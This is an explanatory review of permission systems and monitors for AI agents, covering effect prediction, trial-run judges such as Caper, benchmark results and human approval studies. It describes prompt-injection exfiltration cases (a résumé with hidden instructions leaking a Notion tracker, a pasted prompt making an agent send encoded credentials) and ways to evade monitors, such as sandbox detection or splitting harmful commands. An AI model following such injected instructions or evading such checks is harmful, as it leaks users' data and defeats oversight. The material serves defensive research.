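Almost no attacks got past Claude itself, so the results for GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about its reviewer. Attacks on Sol succeeded in 137 of 720 attempts with no permission checks and in 42 with Auto-review, so roughly three in ten of the attacks that got past the agent also got past the permission system. OpenAI's own figure for prompt injection was 7 in 1,000. Some of the 42 may have used browser actions that never went to the reviewer, and OpenAI released a new version soon after the test. When Yang and colleagues had the agents redo all 128 tasks with the rules stated, the agents proposed nothing out of scope in 384 runs, so the judges had no harmful action to miss.

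## Predicting or observing effects before approval

An agent working on a software project proposes to run "make clean && make", which is meant to delete the results of the last build and rebuild the program. The project's Makefile, a file that lists the steps for such jobs, determines what the command deletes. In an example from *Shall We Approve?*, one project's Makefile deletes only old build results, while another's deletes the source code and its history. A model judge that reads only the request and the command has the same input for both projects, so it will be wrong about one of them.

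Evidence about the command's effects would separate the two. A model could predict the effects from the command and perhaps the Makefile. The prediction may be wrong, but it can cover anything the model has information about, including services outside the project. Running the command in an isolated copy of the project and recording which files disappear would show what actually happened, though only inside the copy.

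### Predicting effects with a model

ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2024) is an early example of prediction. It uses a language model to imitate the tools an agent calls, so testers can look for risky behaviour without running the real tools. *Shall We Approve?* points out that the model's prediction of what a call does may differ from what the code behind the call does.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses predictions to check an agent's actions before they run. In its main example, an agent gets one project working by changing the computer's Python version, which breaks other software that needs the old version. SafePred gives a model the task, the current screen, the agent's recent actions and a set of safety policies. The model predicts the proposed action's immediate effects and how it may affect the rest of the task, for instance by making something impossible to undo. It then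 lists the policies the action would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent receives an explanation and has to revise its plan.

With GPT-4o as the agent, SafePred raised compliance with safety policies from 87% to 99% on OS-Harm, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and from 54.8% to 97.6% on WASP, which tests prompt injection against web agents. The agent also completed more tasks on both. On OS-Harm it used nearly twice as many tokens and took about three times as long.

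These results provide little evidence about delayed harm, which is the reason for predicting effects. Chen and colleagues counted every WASP attack as a short-term risk and classed 44 OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks. The agent already complied in 41 of the 44 without any protection, so SafePred could improve only three. The paper's other results imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 tasks with SafePred and 10 without it. The 35% completion rate that the paper gives for these tasks is the rate for the whole benchmark. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks mostly cover immediate violations.

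*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network to predict an action's effects, because written predictions are slow to produce. The network keeps a numerical summary of the session and updates it as if the proposed action had already run. From the updated summary, it computes one score for immediate harm and another for harm that the session may be building up to. A high immediate score blocks the action, and a high combined score puts it on hold.

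In one of their examples, an agent finds a confidential internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public sharing link. Each step looks routine, but together they make the file public.

DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per check. Lin and colleagues trained it on sessions from SafetyDrift, a benchmark of risks that build up over several steps. On held-out sessions from that benchmark, it flagged 96.3% of unsafe sessions and 3.7% of safe ones. On three other benchmarks, with the same thresholds, it flagged between 74% and 77% of unsafe sessions and between 10% and 29% of safe ones. A permission system that interrupted 29% of safe sessions would annoy most users. DreamGuard also produces only scores, so someone deciding whether to override it can't tell from the output who would receive the file.

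In the same comparison, SafePred flagged 37.0% of unsafe SafetyDrift sessions and 44.4% of safe ones, which is worse than chance. Lin and colleagues measured whether SafePred raised an alarm, while Chen and colleagues measured how the agent behaved after receiving its advice. The results therefore don't directly conflict, but they suggest that success on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

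### Does more prediction make agents safer?

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined predictions separately from the decisions based on them. They tested seven models as predictors, and four of those also as agents, in simulated office workflows and household tasks. The agents worked without predictions, with predictions they could ask for and ignore, or with a binding check that could block each action.

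The office scores below measure, out of 100, how well the agent followed rules about tools, files and information flow. The household figures are the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task and the benchmark confirmed it did so safely.

| Agent's model | Office: none | Office: optional | Office: binding | Household: none | Household: optional | Household: binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
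| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

Optional predictions lowered the office safety score for two of the four models, while the binding check raised it for all four. That is encouraging for permission systems, which are also binding. But in the household tasks the binding check helped only Gemini. It also multiplied token use by 6.31 in the office workflows and by 3.15 in the household tasks, and GLM's task completion score in the office fell from 85.7 to 77.3.

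When predictions were optional, agents asked for one in 25% to 47% of office sessions. They usually changed their next action afterwards, but at most 20% of the recorded changes turned an unsafe action into a safe one. Some agents treated a favourable prediction as permission. One agent prepared a compliance report, received a risk score of zero and filed the report. The benchmark then recorded a breach of an access rule.

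Predictions were less reliable for later actions. Zhao and colleagues gave each predictor the beginning of a recorded session and asked whether a particular action, up to five steps after the current one, would be risky. For several models, recall of risky actions fell sharply after the current action, while overall accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy can stay high despite such misses because most actions are safe. If 5 of 100 actions are risky, a predictor that labels every action safe is 95% accurate but has a recall of zero. One model, Qwen-AgentWorld, kept a fairly stable recall.

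Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the agents' safety depended on the content of the predictions by corrupting them. When they replaced the explanations with irrelevant text, Qwen's office score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, but its task completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The irrelevant text still came with the original risk verdict, which could block the action, so the result shows only that Qwen didn't need a sensible explanation to stay within the rules. Gemini did worse on both measures with irrelevant text.

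Reversing the verdicts as well gave Qwen a safety score of 90.1 and a completion score of 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule, so the safety score is misleading without the completion score.

In a last variation, Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictions with the results of running each action in a separate sandbox. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4, but the scores of Qwen and GLM fell slightly. Zhao and colleagues explain that evidence about one action doesn't prevent a violation later in the session.

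### Running the command first

Caper, the permission system that *Shall We Approve?* presents, bases every decision about a shell command on a trial run. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. For each command, Caper does the following:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command in the container with the network off, records what the command does, and keeps the output from the agent for now.
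3. It condenses the recording into a short effects report.
4. A model judge reads the user's task, the session so far, the command and the effects report, then allows or blocks the command.
5. If the judge allows the command, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If the judge blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why, so that it can look for a safer way.

The effects report covers lasting changes to files, attempts to connect to other computers, and output. For output and connection attempts, it also names files the same process had read beforehand. It includes any reading of passwords or keys, even if nothing else happened, but omits their values. It shows what changed in small text files. The median effects report is 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the full recording, most of which is routine activity. The judge is instructed not to obey text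 in the effects report or assume that a command is safe because it made no connection.

In one test, an agent ran a script that was supposed to check a project's dependencies. Nothing in the command's text suggested otherwise, but the trial run showed that the script read a file of credentials and tried to contact outside servers, and the judge blocked it.

The snapshot and the recording add about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. The judge typically takes another three seconds, about the same as without an effects report.

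### The two benchmarks

One test of Caper used *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 716 tasks in simulated software projects. Some tasks hide an attacker's instructions in the project's files. Others offer the agent a dangerous shortcut, or contain a warning against carrying out the request as given. SABER uses rules and a model to check the agent's commands and their results for harm, so an agent gets no credit for a cautious answer after a harmful action.

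Hu and colleagues tested 13 models without a permission system. Excluding runs in which the agent failed or refused needlessly, even the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, did harm in 54.7% of runs. *Shall We Approve?* used only the 682 tasks that need only a shell, counted all outcomes, and corrected false alarms in the scoring. Its rates are therefore lower, and rates should be compared only within one study. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, did harm in 79.6% of runs in the original study and 52.7% in the later one.

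The other benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, tests whether a permission system can recognise harm that the command's text doesn't show. It has 102 dangerous tasks, in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that does the job but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. The harmful code may be in a script, behind a Makefile, at the end of a chain of scripts, or in a compiled program that is hard to read. Each task has a safe twin with the same request, command and files, except that the tool does no harm. Blocking the tool in a safe twin is therefore a mistake.

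*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes YoloFS, a file system that lets an agent run a command, shows the agent what changed, and allows it to return to an earlier snapshot. The user reviews the accumulated changes before they become permanent. YoloFS-Ext extends the tests for YoloFS.

### Results on dangerous tasks and safe twins

The table compares Caper with six other systems. CARE is a rule-based checker that refers unclear cases to a model. TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard are guard models, trained to classify requests or actions as safe or unsafe. The agent used GLM-5.3-Flash throughout.

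| Permission system | SABER tasks ending in harm | YoloFS-Ext dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
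| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code, because both used the same agent program and the same model as judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Replacing auto mode's judge with Caper reduced the share of tasks ending in harm by about a third on SABER and by almost nine-tenths on YoloFS-Ext. The figures for auto mode may not hold when Anthropic's own model is the judge.

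On YoloFS-Ext, the systems that read only text blocked dangerous commands about as often as they blocked the harmless counterparts. Qwen3Guard blocked no commands on this benchmark, so its perfect record on the harmless ones doesn't show that it can tell the two apart. TS-Guard blocked nearly 39% of all commands, but it blocked the harmful one in only 8.8% of dangerous tasks. More tasks ended in harm with TS-Guard than with no permission system, perhaps because it stopped the agent from inspecting tools before using them.

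CARE did much better in its developers' own tests on 549 single commands, where it caught 75.9% of the dangerous ones and blocked 0.9% of the safe ones (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *CARE*). It examines a command's structure, the type of operation, the paths it names and known dangerous patterns. This works well for a command that visibly deletes system logs. In YoloFS-Ext, the command only starts a tool, and CARE blocked the harmful command in 2.0% of dangerous tasks. By design, CARE judges a command without the user's request or the session's history, and it doesn't run the command to see what it does.

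Like Caper, YoloFS observes changes to files, but it leaves the agent to judge them after the command has run. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 3 of those ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 tasks in which it undid nothing. Undoing a change also can't take back a password that a command has already sent. *Shall We Approve?* gives this as the reason YoloFS did worse on SABER than no permission system, but the difference is only 1.5 percentage points and could be due to chance.

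Caper reduced harm on SABER partly by preventing agents from finishing tasks. The share of tasks they completed safely fell from 57.4% without a permission system to 48.6% with Caper, while justified refusals and pauses for the user rose from 9.1% to 19.1%. Caper blocked at least one command in 78.8% of SABER tasks, but SABER has no safe twins, so nobody knows how many of those blocks were mistakes. The 1.0% rate from YoloFS-Ext covers only the command that runs the tool and is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary work.

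### Predicted and observed effects compared

*Shall We Approve?* also tested predictions and trial runs with the same judge on YoloFS-Ext. For the predictions, a model read the command and followed references to other files up to three levels deep.

| What the judge received | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Session only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Session and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
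| Session and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting effects left harm in slightly fewer tasks than observing them (4 rather than 8). But the judge blocked 63 of the 102 safe twins when it used predicted effects, and only 1 when it used observed effects. A developer using predicted effects would find most harmless tools blocked, and would probably turn the judge off or write a broad rule to bypass it.

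The predicting model's inability to read compiled programs can explain only some of the false blocks. The judge blocked every safe twin that used a compiled program, but it also blocked 46% of those whose harmless code was in a readable script. *Shall We Approve?* attributes the false blocks to uncertainty, since predicting that a tool will do no harm doesn't rule out harm. An observed list of changed files shows directly whether the tool did harm, at least in that run.

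A judge that saw a command's observed effects sometimes did worse with more context. When it received only the command and the effects report, 1.0% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm and it blocked no safe twins. Adding the whole session raised harm to 7.8%, possibly because the session made some side effects look authorised. In YoloFS-Ext, the harm never affects a file that the user's request names or produces, so the judge can do without the request. On SABER, and in most real work, the user may have asked for a file to be deleted, so the judge needs to see the request.

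The judge also has to be good enough to use the evidence. When a weaker model was the judge, showing it the observed effects cut the share of twins it blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

### How far this applies to exposure

YoloFS-Ext covers only deletion and overwriting. SABER is more relevant because 104 of its 682 tasks concern information leaks and 66 concern outbound network traffic. In the leak tasks, harm fell from 27.2% without a permission system to 18.5% under auto mode and 4.3% with Caper. Trial runs therefore appear to help when a command itself reads a secret and then reveals it or tries to send it. The text of such a command may not name a recipient, but the recording of the trial run can show one.

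For the contract summary, the apparent recipient is already known. Caper doesn't check messaging tools, but if the agent posted the summary with a shell command, the trial run would show a process that had read the contract and tried to contact the chat service. The result would be the same whether or not the channel had link previews, a forwarding integration or an open archive, because these run on other companies' computers after the post arrives. Letting the trial post go through would reveal more, but the price could reach the outside site during the trial.

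Simulated services avoid that danger, and SABER uses them for its network tasks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their ability to measure downstream network effects. A simulated chat service fetches links only if its designer thought to include previews, and copies posts to a partner only if the designer knew about the integration.

Turning the network off also makes commands that need it fail, such as those that download something. They fail even if the judge approves them, because Caper keeps the result of the trial run and doesn't run an allowed command again. *Shall We Approve?* suggests allowing selected domains, such as sites that distribute software packages, because a rollback removes whatever they return. But a rollback can't remove what the command sent to them, and the Claude Cowork incident showed that an approved domain can be used to pass a user's files to somebody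 else.

A trial run also shows only what a program does on one occasion. The program may behave differently tomorrow, or detect that it is in a sandbox and delay its harmful behavior. An attacker could also divide a harmful change among several commands that each look innocent. Neither benchmark includes attackers who adapt to Caper. Even without an attacker, a trial run can't predict later changes that alter an action's effects, such as the team making a private repository public.

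Before the agent posts, a model could in principle use general knowledge to warn about some of these later events, such as a chat program fetching a link or a company indexing its archives. But general knowledge isn't enough to determine whether this particular channel has previews or an integration. None of these studies measured how well models predict such effects. If the results on safe twins apply here, a judge that receives such warnings would also block many harmless posts.

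## Asking a person to approve

When a permission system can't tell who will end up with the data, it usually asks the user. Auto mode does this after repeated refusals, and Microsoft's sample Teams policy does it when a channel includes people who couldn't read the source. Many products ask far more often. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Four relied on frequent approval prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that a permission setting covered. Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance in that mode.

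The argument for asking is that users have information the software lacks. The purchasing manager knows who is supposed to see contract prices, and no tool call contains that. But she would also have to know where the post will go, and a typical prompt shows her only the action and the apparent recipient, as in "Post this message to the purchasing team's channel?" She knows the six people in the channel, so she says yes. To refuse for the right reason, she would have to remember the channel's link previews, its integration and its open archive. If the prompt included the full message, she might notice a price in the link's address, but she still wouldn't learn about the integration or the archive.

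In 31 of the 290 reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reviewed, the approval prompt showed a shell command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code is in the script run. In 80 reports, actions ran under automatic approval, which some users had chosen to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

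### One dangerous command among many prompts

Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic tested how well people review these prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it was safe. Anthropic also had auto mode judge the same commands.

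| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Adding the testers as a second check on auto mode would have helped very little. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, or 89.6% instead of 89.0%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they rarely caught the commands that auto mode missed.

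Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as prompts accumulate. But fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, because roughly five in six testers approved the command even early on.

The exact figures may not hold for developers at work. The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, though knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Each saw only one planted command. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and its announcement doesn't give the testers' false-block rate, so the study compares only misses. These limitations could narrow the gap of 75 percentage points but probably wouldn't reverse it.

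The result may even overstate how well human reviewers can judge downstream effects. A tester could recognise the planted command by reading it, but the manager could read all of the contract summary without learning who else will receive it.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic had earlier put the figure at roughly 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if 99% of the actions were harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. That suggests they read plans more closely than permission prompts, but people may also reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently.

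Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and the two groups of sessions may have involved different kinds of work.

### Agreeing to an instruction

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, a researcher sent an employee an email that looked like an ordinary "can you run this for me?" request from a colleague, with a prompt ready to paste. The employee personally gave the agent the harmful instruction, and the agent sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so the figure measures how reliably the agent followed it, not how often employees fall for such emails.

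The employee had agreed to the instruction without understanding its effect. Anthropic concluded that its model-based defences had nothing unusual to detect, because they rely on what the user wants and the instruction came from the user. Only limits on which files the agent could read and where it could send data would have reliably stopped the leak. The exercise also shows a problem with policies that let a trusted request override a label, since text the user pastes would normally count as trusted.

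Another approval request might not have helped, even if it had displayed the outgoing data. The pasted prompt included an instruction to encode the credentials before sending them, so the employee would have seen an unreadable string of characters unless the software decoded it first.

People also rarely suspect an agent they have chosen to work with. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people do realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that an attacker had compromised. Although 75.3% felt confident that they could notice AI risks, only 8.6% noticed the attack and 2.7% identified it correctly. Security warnings often increased trust in the agent, because people took them as a sign of transparency. Li and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt the task and take little effort to verify.

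### When the question comes too late

Someone who refuses an approval prompt assumes the action hasn't happened yet. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* (January 2026) describes a case in which it already had. Notion is an app for shared documents, and its AI assistant can edit them. In the demonstration, a user uploads a job applicant's résumé containing hidden instructions and asks the assistant to help update a hiring tracker. The assistant follows the hidden instructions and inserts an image into the tracker. The image's address points to the attacker's server and contains the tracker's text.

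Notion then asks whether the user trusts the outside site. By then it has already saved the edit, and the user's browser has requested the image, which sends salary expectations and candidate feedback to the attacker. The warning displays the address with the tracker's data in it, so a careful user could see what had leaked, but refusing would not undo it.

PromptArmor says it reported the flaw on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, a company that handles vulnerability reports, and learned five days later that the report had been closed as "Not Applicable". It says that it went public on 7 January, that Notion contacted it the same day, and that Notion had confirmed a fix by the next day. PromptArmor later said that HackerOne had assessed the report before it reached Notion's team. Notion's help page on prompt injection lists user approval for suspicious links as a safeguard and doesn't mention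 the incident.

Notion could leak data while waiting for the user to answer if it displayed a draft of the edit that loaded the image. PromptArmor found this weakness in Notion's email assistant, where an image in a draft could leak data before anyone sent the email. The software therefore has to wait for the user's answer before it loads the image or makes the edit.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic also received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had consented to anything. In one case, a repository that a developer downloaded could have a settings file containing a command that ran automatically. Claude Code read that file at startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the answer before reading or running a project's configuration.

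### Fewer prompts that show the data

Microsoft proposes asking users for approval only when it matters, such as when an action could reveal information to someone who didn't already have access. The prompt could then show what data would be shared more widely and with whom. OpenAI's exact-address check rarely asks for confirmation, but when it does, it also shows the user the data about to be sent.

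For the contract summary, such a prompt might read: "The link in this post would send the supplier's name and the agreed price to the operator of an outside website." The manager could answer that without knowing what a link preview is. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also recommends making an action's consequences and reversibility clearer. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI reports testing these prompts on users. Sandboxing can also make prompts much rarer, by 84% in Claude Code's case.

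Yan's study offers little evidence that people decide better when they see fewer prompts. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the user's request, for example by reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

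| How permission worked | Average prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Participant decided every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model allowed some actions and referred the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Participant set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model removed eight prompts about actions the task required and kept all seven about unrequested ones. Participants still approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% when they had to decide everything. Participants who set rules mostly chose to be asked each time, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

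This doesn't rule out a benefit from fewer prompts. The study took about 11 minutes, and even 18 prompts may be too few to cause the fatigue that Anthropic observed after 50. Participants may also have welcomed some unrequested actions, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

The evidence is better for showing people more about the data. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions make the agent build a report from the raw invoice rows instead, and it asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file's name looks ordinary, so a conventional approval prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

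They gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer judged six unsafe requests and six harmless ones.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact arguments, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
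| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last version of the prompt shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, with links to the supporting evidence. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising that information around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points and its interval includes zero. The two most detailed prompts also repeated the user's original restriction, which may explain some of the improvement.

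Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests and took about twice as long as with the short description. They might do worse at work, where far fewer than half of requests are unsafe. The prompts in the study were also always correct. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but mistaken statement could mislead reviewers, and they haven't tested whether reviewers would notice the mistake.

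Their study supports showing where the data came from, but the invoice example ends with the auditor. Neither user study tested prompts that name people who would receive the data after the apparent recipient. The permission system would have to identify those people before it could write such a prompt, and it often asks the user because it can't identify them.

Hossain and colleagues suggest that in such cases the prompt should state what is missing. In their software tests, the system instead blocked any action it lacked the evidence to judge. When some of the system's records were missing, agents completed only 76.7% of harmless tasks. For the contract summary, the prompt could state that an integration copies the channel's posts to an unknown destination. The manager could then ask whoever installed the integration where the posts go, or remove the price and post the rest.
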